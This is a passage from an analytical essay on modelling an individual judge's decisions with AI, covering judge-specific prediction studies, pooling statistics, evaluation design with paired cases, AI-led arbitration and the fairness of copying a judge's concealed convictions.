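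Their second reason is that the case was so specialised that improvements might not carry over to other cases. This concern holds for a single war-crimes appeal but less so for a judge's whole record, although eight tenancy cases may be nearly as narrow. Their third reason is that fine-tuning requires many contestable decisions about the data, the base model, the role of experts and the standard of success. Writing a description of Dolan for a prompt also requires many contestable decisions, and the builder can at least try several versions and compare their predictions with later votes.

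A willing judge could explain her past decisions in private, much as the participants in the interview-based simulations talked about their lives. She might give reasons she would never publish, or she might repeat the published ones, either from caution or because she believes them.

### Learning from outcomes

A judge's general leaning is fairly easy to learn from outcomes. *The Judge Variable* reviews several examples. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 65 per cent accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta studied asylum decisions, and their model's score rose from 89.8 to 93.8 when they restricted the data to three judges who granted asylum very often and three who hardly ever did. Wang and colleagues made several copies of a set of criminal cases, raised or lowered the sentences in each copy by a known amount,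 and trained a model on each. The models' predictions differed in line with these changes, so a model trained on outcomes can learn a difference in severity that isn't stated in any of the text.

*The Judge Variable* trains a separate model for each of 13 French appeals judges. The data are 18,937 rulings on which parent a child should live with, an area where French law leaves judges a lot of discretion. A language model extracted facts from each judgment, such as what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted and whether a parent lived near the school. Three standard machine-learning methods then predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Each specialist model learnt from one judge's rulings, which numbered between 308 and 824. A generalist model learnt from 11,975 rulings by the other judges.

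Children went to live with their mothers in 67 per cent of the rulings, so a model that always predicted this would be right two-thirds of the time. The study therefore reports *macro-F1*, a score out of 100 that rewards a model for finding the cases with each outcome, penalises false alarms, and gives rare outcomes the same weight as common ones. Its headline comparison, 92.85 for the best specialist against 82.63 for the best generalist, is misleading because the two figures come from different cases. The specialist was tested on 63 rulings by a judge the study calls Orillon, only seven of which ordered shared custody. In a second run of the same method, with a different balance of training examples, Orillon's specialist scored 86.5 and the generalist 88.6 on the same 63 rulings.

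The result is more modest when the models are compared on the same judge's cases. The specialist beat the generalist for all 13 judges with one method and for 9 of the 13 with each of the other two. Averaging the study's figures over the judges gives the specialists leads of 5.3, 2.9 and 5.8 points across the three methods. The specialists also usually did worse on other judges' cases than on their own judge's, which is what we would expect if they had learnt something personal to that judge.

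Part of this lead may come from how the study divided the data. It set aside a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing, but it counted each child as a separate ruling, and the average case involved nearly two children. The study describes no step to keep siblings together. If one child was in the training data and her brother was in the test data, the specialist had in effect been trained on the answer, while the generalist, trained only on other judges' rulings, had not. Some of the extracted facts, such as whether the father was a fit parent, are also close to conclusions. Most of the 13 judges sat in a single city, so a specialist could also have learnt the habits of a court rather than of an individual judge.

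Two of the judges, Orillon and Gargote, sat in Lyon, which allows a rough check on whether their models learned personal patterns. The scores here come from the method on which specialists did best overall. On Orillon's cases, Orillon's own model scored 90, the generalist 82 and Gargote's model 80, which suggests that Orillon's pattern was personal. But on Gargote's cases, Gargote's own model scored 86, Orillon's model 83 and the generalist 77, so most of what looked personal about Gargote may have been shared with Orillon.

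The models seem to have learnt how much weight each judge gave to different facts. They did not learn style, because they never saw any text. Practical matters such as housing and work accounted for 31 per cent of the predictive weight in one judge's model and 9 per cent in another's. Such a weighting is closer to a personal conviction than a general leaning towards mothers or fathers would be. But the study covers only custody, so it can't show whether the way a judge decides these cases is part of her wider outlook or an exception to it. The models also had at least 38 times as many rulings on custody as Dolan has on tenancies.

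### One model for many judges

Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, built a shared model with a personal component. They used 13,937 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers, and predicted whether the claimant won, lost, partly won or got some other result. One way to tell a model who the judge is would be to put the name in the prompt and fine-tune it to write the outcome. Their alternative gives each judge a list of numbers, which training adjusts along with the rest of the model. Since the same judge can matter a lot in one kind of case and hardly at all in another, a *gate* controls how much influence the numbers have:

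$$g_k = \sigma\big(W[c_k; v_j] + b\big)$$

Here $c_k$ represents the parts of the case relevant to outcome $k$, and $v_j$ represents judge $j$. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0, where the judge's numbers have no effect, and 1, where they count in full. The weights $W$ and $b$ are the same for every judge.

| Model | How it learns who the judge is | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
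| Small | Not told | 49.6 |
| Small | Judge's numbers, no gate | 43.4 |
| Small | Judge's numbers, with gate | 52.7 |
| Large | Not told | 57.2 |
| Large | Name in the prompt | 60.1 |
| Large, also trained on detailed outcomes | Not told | 59.2 |
| Large, also trained on detailed outcomes | Name in the prompt | 60.1 |
| Large, also trained on detailed outcomes | Judge's numbers, with gate | 65.2 |

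The "detailed outcomes" are eleven finer categories, such as a claim struck out because the claimant stopped pursuing it. Sójka and colleagues conclude that a learned component works much better than a name in a prompt, and the last two rows seem to support this. But the models in those rows also differ in how they produce predictions, and the comparison lacks a version of the best model that isn't told who the judge is. The gated component added 3 points in the small model, while the name in the prompt added 3 points in the large one without the detailed outcomes and 1 point with them. So knowing the judge may add only a few points, however the model gets that information, and much of the final jump may have another cause. Sójka and colleagues also ran each version only once.

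They did test directly whether the models used the judge's identity. For each of the 2,091 test cases, they kept the facts the same, replaced the judge with 32 others in turn, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The average change was 0.141 for the model with the learned component and 0.055 for the one with the name in its prompt. The learned component therefore makes the model more sensitive to who is judging. It is harder to know whether the predictions change in the right way, because the other 32 judges never decided those cases.

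A gate like this could in principle do what Dolan's stand-in needs, because it depends on both the case and the judge. It could open for Dolan in tenancy appeals and stay nearly shut elsewhere. But its weights are shared across judges, so it will mostly learn where judges in general differ. When Sójka and colleagues mapped the judges' numbers, the main division was between judges associated with procedural endings, such as default judgments, and judges associated with decisions on the merits. This broad tendency may partly reflect how the tribunal assigns cases. Sójka and colleagues acknowledge that, because the facts came from finished judgments, some predictions may rest on how a judge writes up a case. They also included judges with as few as two cases, about whom the model can have learnt very little.

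### Evaluators outside the courts

In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents. The experts scored qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. Although they had the same written criteria, experts scoring the same idea often agreed on exact scores at close to the rate expected by chance. They agreed somewhat more about which ideas were in the better half.

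The researchers then asked several sizes of Qwen3, an open model, to predict an expert's score for a new idea. They gave the model either the criteria alone, up to nine scores by other experts, or up to nine scores by that expert. All the examples came from different patents, so the model couldn't copy an answer. With the criteria alone, agreement with the expert was near zero on many qualities. Other experts' scores usually helped, and the expert's own scores helped more on most qualities, especially in larger models. On a coarser measure of how well the model selected ideas, the expert's own scores raised the result from 0.59 to 0.71 for technical validity, but only from 0.75 to 0.78 for specificity.

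This involved only few-shot prompting, with no training, so it is encouraging that nine examples made a difference. But the experts differed a lot in how generous they were, particularly about market size. If an expert's nine scores are mostly 1s and 2s, a model can improve its predictions by guessing low, without learning what she values. Hirota and colleagues have some evidence that the model learned more than how generous each expert was. When two experts agreed more with each other, the explanations the model wrote for them were also more alike, but only when it had seen the experts' own scores. A stricter test would compare the model with a program that always gives the expert's average score. The model also rated its own confidence, and the researchers discarded predictions rated below 80 out of 100. That would be sensible for a tool that can pass difficult ideas to a human, but a model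 standing in for a judge has to decide the difficult cases too.

### Eight tenancy cases

Unlike these experts' scores, most of Dolan's record is irrelevant to the question. A model that gets only her six votes for tenants wrong will still match 98.5 per cent of her 400 decisions, so training will do little to correct it. The builder can give the tenancy cases more weight by repeating them, as *The Judge Variable* did with the rarer custody outcomes. But repeating eight cases fifty times each adds no information about a ninth, and the model may simply memorise them.

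Even a perfect learner couldn't conclude much from eight votes. Dolan sided with the tenant in six of them, or 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for her underlying rate runs from 35 to 97 per cent. She could be an ordinary conservative with an unusual run of votes, or a judge who almost never evicts anyone. If conservative judges side with tenants 30 per cent of the time, one of them would produce six or more tenant votes out of eight by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. But this is much weaker evidence if the builder found the pattern by searching, because across fifty subjects with eight cases each, a judge with no special convictions would have a 43 per cent chance of showing at least one run like this.

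The usual statistical remedy for scarce data is *pooling*, which combines a person's own record with those of similar people. A simple version treats the average conservative judge as $m$ extra votes, of which 30 per cent are for the tenant. The estimate of Dolan's rate is then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{6 + 0.3m}{8 + m}$$

The value of $m$ should be larger when conservative judges vote more alike, because their average is then a better guide to any one of them. The builder can estimate $m$ from the judges' votes. The table assumes that judges' rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions.

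| How much conservative judges differ | $m$ | Estimate for Dolan | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0 | 75% | 35–97% |
| A great deal | 2 | 66% | 36–90% |
| Moderately | 10 | 50% | 28–72% |
| Hardly at all | 40 | 38% | 24–51% |

Pooling makes the estimate more certain but also pulls it towards the average. At $m = 10$ the model gives Dolan an even chance of siding with the tenant or the landlord, and above that it predicts that she will side with the landlord. Her own votes would outweigh the average if she decided enough tenancy cases, since their weight is $n/(n+m)$ for $n$ cases. With 80 cases and the same voting pattern, the estimate at $m = 10$ would be a 70 per cent chance that she sides with the tenant. But if tenancies stay at 2 per cent of her work, she would have to decide 4,000 appeals to reach 80 tenancy cases.

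If conservative judges differ moderately and each has eight tenancy cases, pooling reduces the typical error in estimating a judge's rate from 15 percentage points to 10 across the bench. But for a judge whose true rate is 90 per cent, it increases the typical error from 11 points to 34. A builder who checks only the average error will therefore miss that pooling, which improves the estimates for nearly every judge, makes them worse for judges like Dolan. Shared models with personal components carry the same risk whenever training keeps the personal component close to the average, as it often does to avoid overfitting to a few cases.

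If the builder uses Dolan's other 392 decisions to choose which colleagues to pool her with, she will be grouped with conservatives, the judges least like her on tenancies. Pooling her instead with judges who favour tenants would raise the estimate, but the builder would already have to know that she favours tenants too.

A better method allows for the possibility that Dolan is an exception. Suppose that 95 per cent of conservative judges side with tenants 30 per cent of the time, and the other 5 per cent do so 90 per cent of the time. Six tenant votes out of eight are about 15 times as likely from a judge in the smaller group, which gives Dolan a 44 per cent chance of belonging to it. If she sided with tenants in six of her next eight cases too, the chance would rise to 92 per cent. This kind of pooling pulls predictions for an exceptional judge towards the average less and less as her votes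 accumulate, and it needs far fewer than 80 cases. But the builder must know how common such exceptions are. If only one conservative judge in a hundred favours tenants, the same first eight votes give Dolan a 13 per cent chance of being an exception.

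## Testing a stand-in and deciding what it may be used for

Ellen Dolan's eight tenancy votes are too few to both train a model and check it, so the builder has to write most of the test cases and Dolan has to decide them. We assume for now that she is willing.

### How often Dolan agrees with herself

Dolan's votes are partly random, and no stand-in can predict the random part. To measure it, the builder should give her some appeals twice, several weeks apart, changing the names and the order of the facts so that she is less likely to remember her answer. The rate at which she repeats her earlier decision is her *self-agreement ceiling*.

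Researchers have measured how consistently people make moral choices about kidney transplants. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes asking the same people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports on 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Each session contained 60 choices between two imaginary patients, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs between the patients.

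Someone who departs from her usual answer with probability $d$ gives the same answer on two occasions with probability

$$(1-d)^2 + d^2$$

which is 89 per cent when $d$ is 0.06 and 68 per cent when it is 0.2. A stand-in that always gave her usual answer would match her 94 or 80 per cent of the time. The ceiling therefore slightly understates what a perfect stand-in could achieve.

Dolan needs separate ceilings for ordinary appeals, tenancy appeals and borderline cases, since she will probably waver most on the borderline ones. The kidney figures are only a rough guide to hers, because the participants were paid survey respondents and fewer than a third of the 1,410 provided three valid sessions.

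### Baselines and separate scores

The builder also needs to compare the model's score with those of two crude baselines. One predicts that Dolan will vote as most judges on her court would in that kind of case. The other uses only her ideology and predicts that she will vote as a typical judge with her general record would. A model that can't beat both has learnt nothing useful about Dolan in particular.

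Models can fail this test even when their answers seem informed. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models six facts about each of 340 Americans, such as age, education and party, and had them predict each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. They compared these predictions with those of a standard statistical formula that used the same six facts and had been fitted to other respondents. In four of the six comparisons, the model's predictions agreed with people's actual answers less well than the formula's did. In the other two, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

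Tenancy cases need a third baseline, a rule that always predicts a vote for the tenant. If Dolan sides with residential tenants nine times out of ten, this rule will match 90 per cent of her votes in those cases without containing any information about the limits of her sympathy. Only cases in which she votes against someone who resembles the tenants she usually supports can reveal this flaw.

Suppose the builder tests two models on 100 appeals, five of which involve Dolan's commitment. The table shows how often each model matches her votes.

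| | 95 ordinary cases | 5 commitment cases | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 20% | 81.75% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Model A has the higher total score, although it almost always misses the commitment. It leads by 5 points on ordinary cases and trails by 60 on commitment cases, so its total is higher whenever commitment cases make up less than one-thirteenth of the test. A builder who went by the total would choose a model of a conservative judge who makes no exception for tenants. That model might be acceptable for forecasting Dolan's whole caseload next year, but it would badly mislead a landlord's lawyer.

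Five cases are too few to be sure even of this. The usual formula for a margin of error puts Model B's true rate on commitment cases between 45 and 115 per cent, but a rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the model had matched all five votes, the same formula would have given a margin of error of zero. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, advises against using this formula for small test sets and recommends more suitable methods. The next table uses an exact method for yes-or-no results.

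| Commitment cases | 95% range for a model that matches 80% | 95% range for a model that matches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28–99% | 1–72% |
| 20 | 56–94% | 6–44% |
| 50 | 66–90% | 10–34% |
| 100 | 71–87% | 13–29% |

Twenty cases are enough to tell these two models apart. A test of about 28 cases has a nine-in-ten chance of showing that a model with a true rate of 80 per cent beats a coin toss. The builder should therefore plan for at least 30 commitment cases, or 50 to 100 to measure how good the model is. The cases must also differ from one another, because fifty versions of one eviction provide little more information than one. The judges in the war-crimes experiment had an hour per case. At that pace, 50 appeals would take Dolan more than a working week, even if she repeated none of them.

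### Pairs, borderline cases and new wording

A model can match Dolan's votes for the wrong reason. Paired cases help to rule this out. In one version of an appeal, a family with two children is behind on the rent and about to lose its home. In the other, the same family is behind on the mortgage. The builder then calculates

$$\text{tenancy effect} = P(\text{family wins} \mid \text{rents}) - P(\text{family wins} \mid \text{owns})$$

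If Dolan sides with the family in 90 per cent of the rental cases and 20 per cent of the mortgage cases, her effect is 0.7. A model that favours anyone about to lose a home might side with the family in 90 per cent of both, an effect of zero.

The war-crimes experiment varied the law as well as the defendant, and the same design would be useful here. The builder could write each appeal in four versions, with the family renting or owning and the notice valid or defective. The results would show whether Dolan overrides the law for tenants or favours them only when the law allows it. The renting and owning versions can't match perfectly, because different rules govern evictions and foreclosures, but they will be close if both raise the same legal question, such as whether a letter reached the family in time. Dolan shouldn't see two versions of an appeal in the same week, but the model can be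 run on them without a gap because nothing carries over between its runs.

The builder should also vary the quality of the arguments. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes an experiment in which Suttle and David Lillis had AI advocates argue appeals that had divided real judges. They assigned the advocates to sides at random and collected 24,000 decisions from 20 models or set-ups. All 20 tended to favour the stronger advocate. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63 and more than 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Nobody has run the same experiment on human judges, so it isn't clear that models are easier to sway. But if landlords usually have the better lawyers, a stand-in could favour landlords for a reason that has nothing to do with Dolan.

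The builder should next test cases that fall just outside the commitment, or so near its edge that the builder can't be sure, such as the barber who sleeps behind his rented shop, the man who rents only the land under his mobile home, and the dentist with a second house. The model may fail to side with a tenant whom Dolan would favour, or it may side with someone she would rule against, and the builder should count these errors separately. Dolan will waver on some of these cases, so the builder should ask her about each one three or four times and compare her rate with the model's. If she sides with the barber two times out of three, a model that gives him a 65 per cent chance is doing well, but one that gives him 0 or 100 per cent is not.

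The last step is to repeat the tests with different wording. Huang and Lee kept the same six facts in the description they gave the models, but moved party affiliation to the start and presented the description as a formal survey record. On one question, this almost doubled GPT-5.4-mini's agreement with real people, raising it by 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash gained only 0.07, and its predictions came no closer to people's answers on average. A builder who tries six prompts on the test cases and reports the best result will therefore overstate how well the model predicts Dolan's decisions. It would be better to choose the wording on practice cases, fix it, and then report how much the scores change when someone else rewrites the appeals.

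### What each use requires

No single pass mark will do for every stand-in, since people want them for such different purposes.

| Use | What the model must reproduce | Most important test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a profession's average | The average decision in each kind of case | Averages for the whole group and its main subgroups |
| Studying disagreement | The range of views and how they combine | Spread of answers, and links between subjects |
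| Forecasting one person | That person's votes, with accurate probabilities | Separate scores, compared with the baselines |
| Advising that person | Their likely vote and the limits of their commitment | Paired and borderline cases |
| Deciding in their name | Their votes, limits and later changes of mind | Regular retesting, with their approval |
| Deciding cases outright | No particular person | Legal accuracy, equal treatment and a working appeal |

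A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In Huang and Lee's study, Gemini 3 Flash's average answer on whether vaccines are safe was within 0.05 points of the real average on a five-point scale. But it put 63 per cent of people in a single category and only 1 per cent in the neutral one, which 26 per cent had chosen. Its answers would have been useful for estimating the average but misleading for studying disagreement. On the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions agreed with individuals' answers about as well as the statistical formula's did, yet it predicted that 34 per cent of people doubted vaccine safety, when 4 per cent did. On the other question, formal prompts improved Claude's agreement with individuals but made its overall distribution of answers less accurate.

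Averages also need checking within groups, since all three models predicted Republicans' views on vaccine safety less accurately than Democrats'.

A forecast of one person's decisions is less demanding than it sounds, because it doesn't have to give her reasons. A lawyer who learns that Dolan has an 80 per cent chance of siding with the tenant can advise the landlord to settle. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, a June 2026 statement from the American Arbitration Association, describes the association's Resolution Simulator, a commercial tool with a similar purpose. It gives one party a non-binding simulated decision to help with planning and settlement, but it doesn't simulate a named arbitrator. Good forecasts may change which cases Dolan hears. If landlords start settling whenever they draw her, the tenancy appeals that still reach her will be unusual, and her past votes will be a poorer guide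 to how she will decide them.

Advice to Dolan herself can be useful even if the model is sometimes wrong, because she can ignore it. But if the model only predicts her view, she gets back what she already thinks. To work as an adviser, it would need to show her the profession's usual answer alongside her own, so she could see when they differ.

Deciding cases outright is a different kind of use, because the parties have a right to a lawful and fair decision, and a model isn't qualified to give one just because it resembles Dolan. Posner and Saran can imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes by applying rules mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results much as courts now review government agencies' decisions.

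### Arbitration with an AI draft

The American Arbitration Association already offers something close to this, an AI arbitrator launched in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who agree to have the case decided on documents alone. According to its statement *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association trained the system on its past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts. The service now covers commercial disputes too.

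Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". The parties first check the AI's summaries of their claims and evidence. A human arbitrator then reviews the AI's summaries of the main issues, its analysis of those issues and its draft award. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see the analysis or the draft.

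It is hard to tell how much of the deciding the human does. The association says that a human always decides the outcome and remains responsible for the award. Its *AAAi Standards for AI in ADR* tell arbitrators to avoid overreliance on technology and to review the evidence directly. But Suttle quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying that the whole concept is "to let the AI lead", while the human's role is to "review and validate" the output. The law firm Travers Smith mentions automation bias, people's tendency to favour what a machine proposes, as a likely concern for parties. The most useful evidence would be how often arbitrators change the result of a draft, but the association's launch statement, rules and current description of the service do not report this.

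A system trained on many arbitrators' awards should reproduce the profession's usual reasoning more than any one person's convictions. Documents-only disputes suit it because nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying. It may still have leanings of its own, as the unmodified models did. If it slightly favoured subcontractors with unpaid invoices, that preference would affect every draft, and an arbitrator who saw one draft at a time would be unlikely to notice. The rules require the human arbitrator to disclose any possible bias, and the association will replace the arbitrator if a party objects on that ground, but the rules include no such procedure for the AI. The association could test the AI for leanings by running the same dispute twice, with the two companies' roles reversed the second time.

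### Should a machine preserve personal variation?

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat unwanted variation as unfair to the people judged. An offender doesn't deserve several extra years in prison because of which judge was free that morning. The landlords in Dolan's court have the same complaint. Two may bring identical appeals, and one loses because a stranger evicted his judge's family decades ago. On this view, a stand-in that left out Dolan's commitment would be an improvement.

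Research on bail gives this argument some support. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will fail to return to court. Posner and Saran describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whose statistical model predicted that risk much better than judges did. Using it could have cut the number of people jailed by 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many of them also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge, which the statute was meant to exclude.

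Posner and Saran draw a different lesson from the same study. Few important disputes depend on one measurable quantity, and most laws leave gaps that somebody has to fill. Judges who bend a statute can prevent absurd or unpopular results, which may help keep public confidence in the courts. Posner and Saran also value the differences between judges' philosophies, which they call a "hive-mind" that a single model may be unable to reproduce. If several judges resist a rule in the same kind of case, a legislature has reason to reconsider it.

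This defence works much better for judges who disagree openly than for Dolan. A judge who writes that the eviction statute is cruel gives other judges an argument to answer and legislators a reason to change the law. Dolan writes about defective notices, so nobody can learn from her experience or argue with it. Her commitment might still help the tenants who come before her, but it adds little to the public debate that makes variety among judges valuable.

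Replacing many judges with one model also changes whom the mistakes harm. Suppose that 100 judges each hear 100 of a state's 10,000 eviction cases, and that each judge leans by 10 percentage points towards landlords or tenants at random. Their leanings change about 1,000 results, but most of these changes offset each other in the state's total, which is typically off by only about 100 cases. One model with a lean of the same size also changes about 1,000 results, but all of them favour the same side. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would still not accept the offsetting as a defence of the judges' errors, because a tenant who loses because of one judge's lean is not helped when another tenant wins because of another's.

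A good reply in defence of the single model is that people can inspect and correct it. A court could run thousands of paired cases through it, find the lean and remove it for everyone, whereas finding the same lean in Dolan would take years and nobody could order her to lose it. But the court would have to test for the right feature, and retraining a model on one subject can change its answers on others. Whoever could correct the model could also steer every eviction decision in the state. Disagreement between judges also helps expose errors, and a single model would produce much less of it.

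In *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, Zhang and Xu (2025) add that machine consistency may make people less willing to accept AI in cases that depend on value judgements. Their evidence is mostly surveys of attitudes to AI in law, which don't separate a dislike of consistency from other objections.

The case for variety supports having many judges, but gives little support to copying one of them. If a court used Dolan's stand-in for all its tenancy appeals, her exception would become the court's policy, and the variety that justified tolerating it would be gone. A court that wants to be kinder to tenants can say so in a published rule. Posner prefers to keep a person in charge of close cases. In the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he said that a human, not a language model, should "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

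### Grounds that the opinion conceals

Posner and Saran warn that if judges decide partly on moral or personal grounds and then justify the result in purely legal terms, a machine that imitates them faithfully will have to do both. Its opinions will not explain how it reached its decisions, and better technology would make this problem worse. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge.

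Dolan's stand-in is hard to correct without making it less like her. A faithful copy would rule for the tenant and write about the notice, leaving out the real ground, which is her personal commitment. If the builder made it state that ground, its opinions would no longer resemble hers, and the landlord would have strong grounds to appeal. If the builder removed the commitment, leaving only the legal reasons, its votes would no longer resemble hers.

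Human judges write opinions every day that omit influences on their decisions, and courts accept this. People tolerate it in Dolan partly because they can't detect it, and she may not be fully aware of it herself. But the builder of her stand-in has a test report showing a tenancy effect of 0.7, so deploying the model with opinions that never mention the effect would mean deliberately misleading the parties.

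An opinion can also be seen as a justification rather than a description of the judge's thinking. On this view, Dolan's opinion is adequate if the law permits the result and her reasons show that it does. This defence is fairly strong when the law leaves both outcomes open, but weak when the notice was valid and she found a defect anyway. The four-version test would show which happens more often in Dolan's decisions, and so how serious the concealment would be in a copy of her.

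Leaving personal commitments out of a model would not guarantee honest explanations. In the same lecture, Posner warned that the reasons AI systems give may not be what produced their decisions. Any model that decides cases or drafts opinions, even one not built to imitate a judge, is therefore worth testing on pairs of cases that differ only in a legally irrelevant fact. If the result changes and the opinion doesn't mention that fact, the opinion has omitted something that affected the result.

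An advisory stand-in largely avoids the dilemma. Dolan can learn from it privately that she has sided with nearly every residential tenant, that this tenant's notice appears valid, and that most of her colleagues would affirm. She can then follow the law, write openly about why she won't, or carry on as before. In each case she makes the decision knowingly and can be held accountable for it.

### Consent and changes of mind

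Dolan's agreement to the test does not settle how anyone may use the result. She can consent to interviews, to deciding practice appeals and to a private adviser built from both. She should know beforehand that the process may reveal a conviction she has never disclosed, and that a landlord who learnt of it might ask her to withdraw from his case. Someone could build a forecasting tool from her published votes without asking her, though it would probably be worse than one built with her help.

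Dolan cannot license a model to decide cases in her name, because she does not own the authority to decide them. The state gave it to her for a limited time and subject to appeal. When she retires, her caseload should go to her successor rather than to a copy of her. The parties' consent also matters. They can give it in private arbitration, and the American Arbitration Association requires both sides to opt in. A tenant facing eviction in a public court usually has no such choice. Parties can consent to a commitment only if they know about it, and a landlord who knew about Dolan's would presumably refuse.

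All of this assumes that her views stay the same. The participants in Keswani and colleagues' study changed how they made decisions within two weeks. Some came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, which could reflect either a considered view or a short cut, while others varied without any clear pattern. Models predicted people less accurately when their answers and decision patterns were unstable, and the predictions for these people got worse over time. Keswani and colleagues conclude that whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither depends on whether the person has adopted new values or was merely tired or distracted, and choices alone do not reliably show which.

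Suppose Dolan, who has sided with tenants in three-quarters of their appeals, now rules for the landlord twice in a row. A judge whose views had not changed would do this about 6 per cent of the time. Dolan's views may have changed, perhaps because she met an elderly landlord ruined by unpaid rent. The rulings may also be due to chance, or the two tenants may have had hopeless cases. At the rate she hears tenancy appeals, it could take many years to tell from her votes whether her views have changed.

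The right response depends on what the model is for. A model used for forecasting should give the new votes some weight, whatever caused them. A model used as an adviser should point out the change and ask Dolan about it. If an institution ever let a model act for her, it should suspend the model in tenancy cases until she explained the change. Her permission for the model to act should also lapse after a fixed period unless she renewed it.

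Retesting becomes harder once she has worked with the model for a while. If she reads its drafts every day, her votes may move towards its predictions, making it seem more accurate even if its information about her is out of date. She should therefore decide the retest cases before seeing its proposals.
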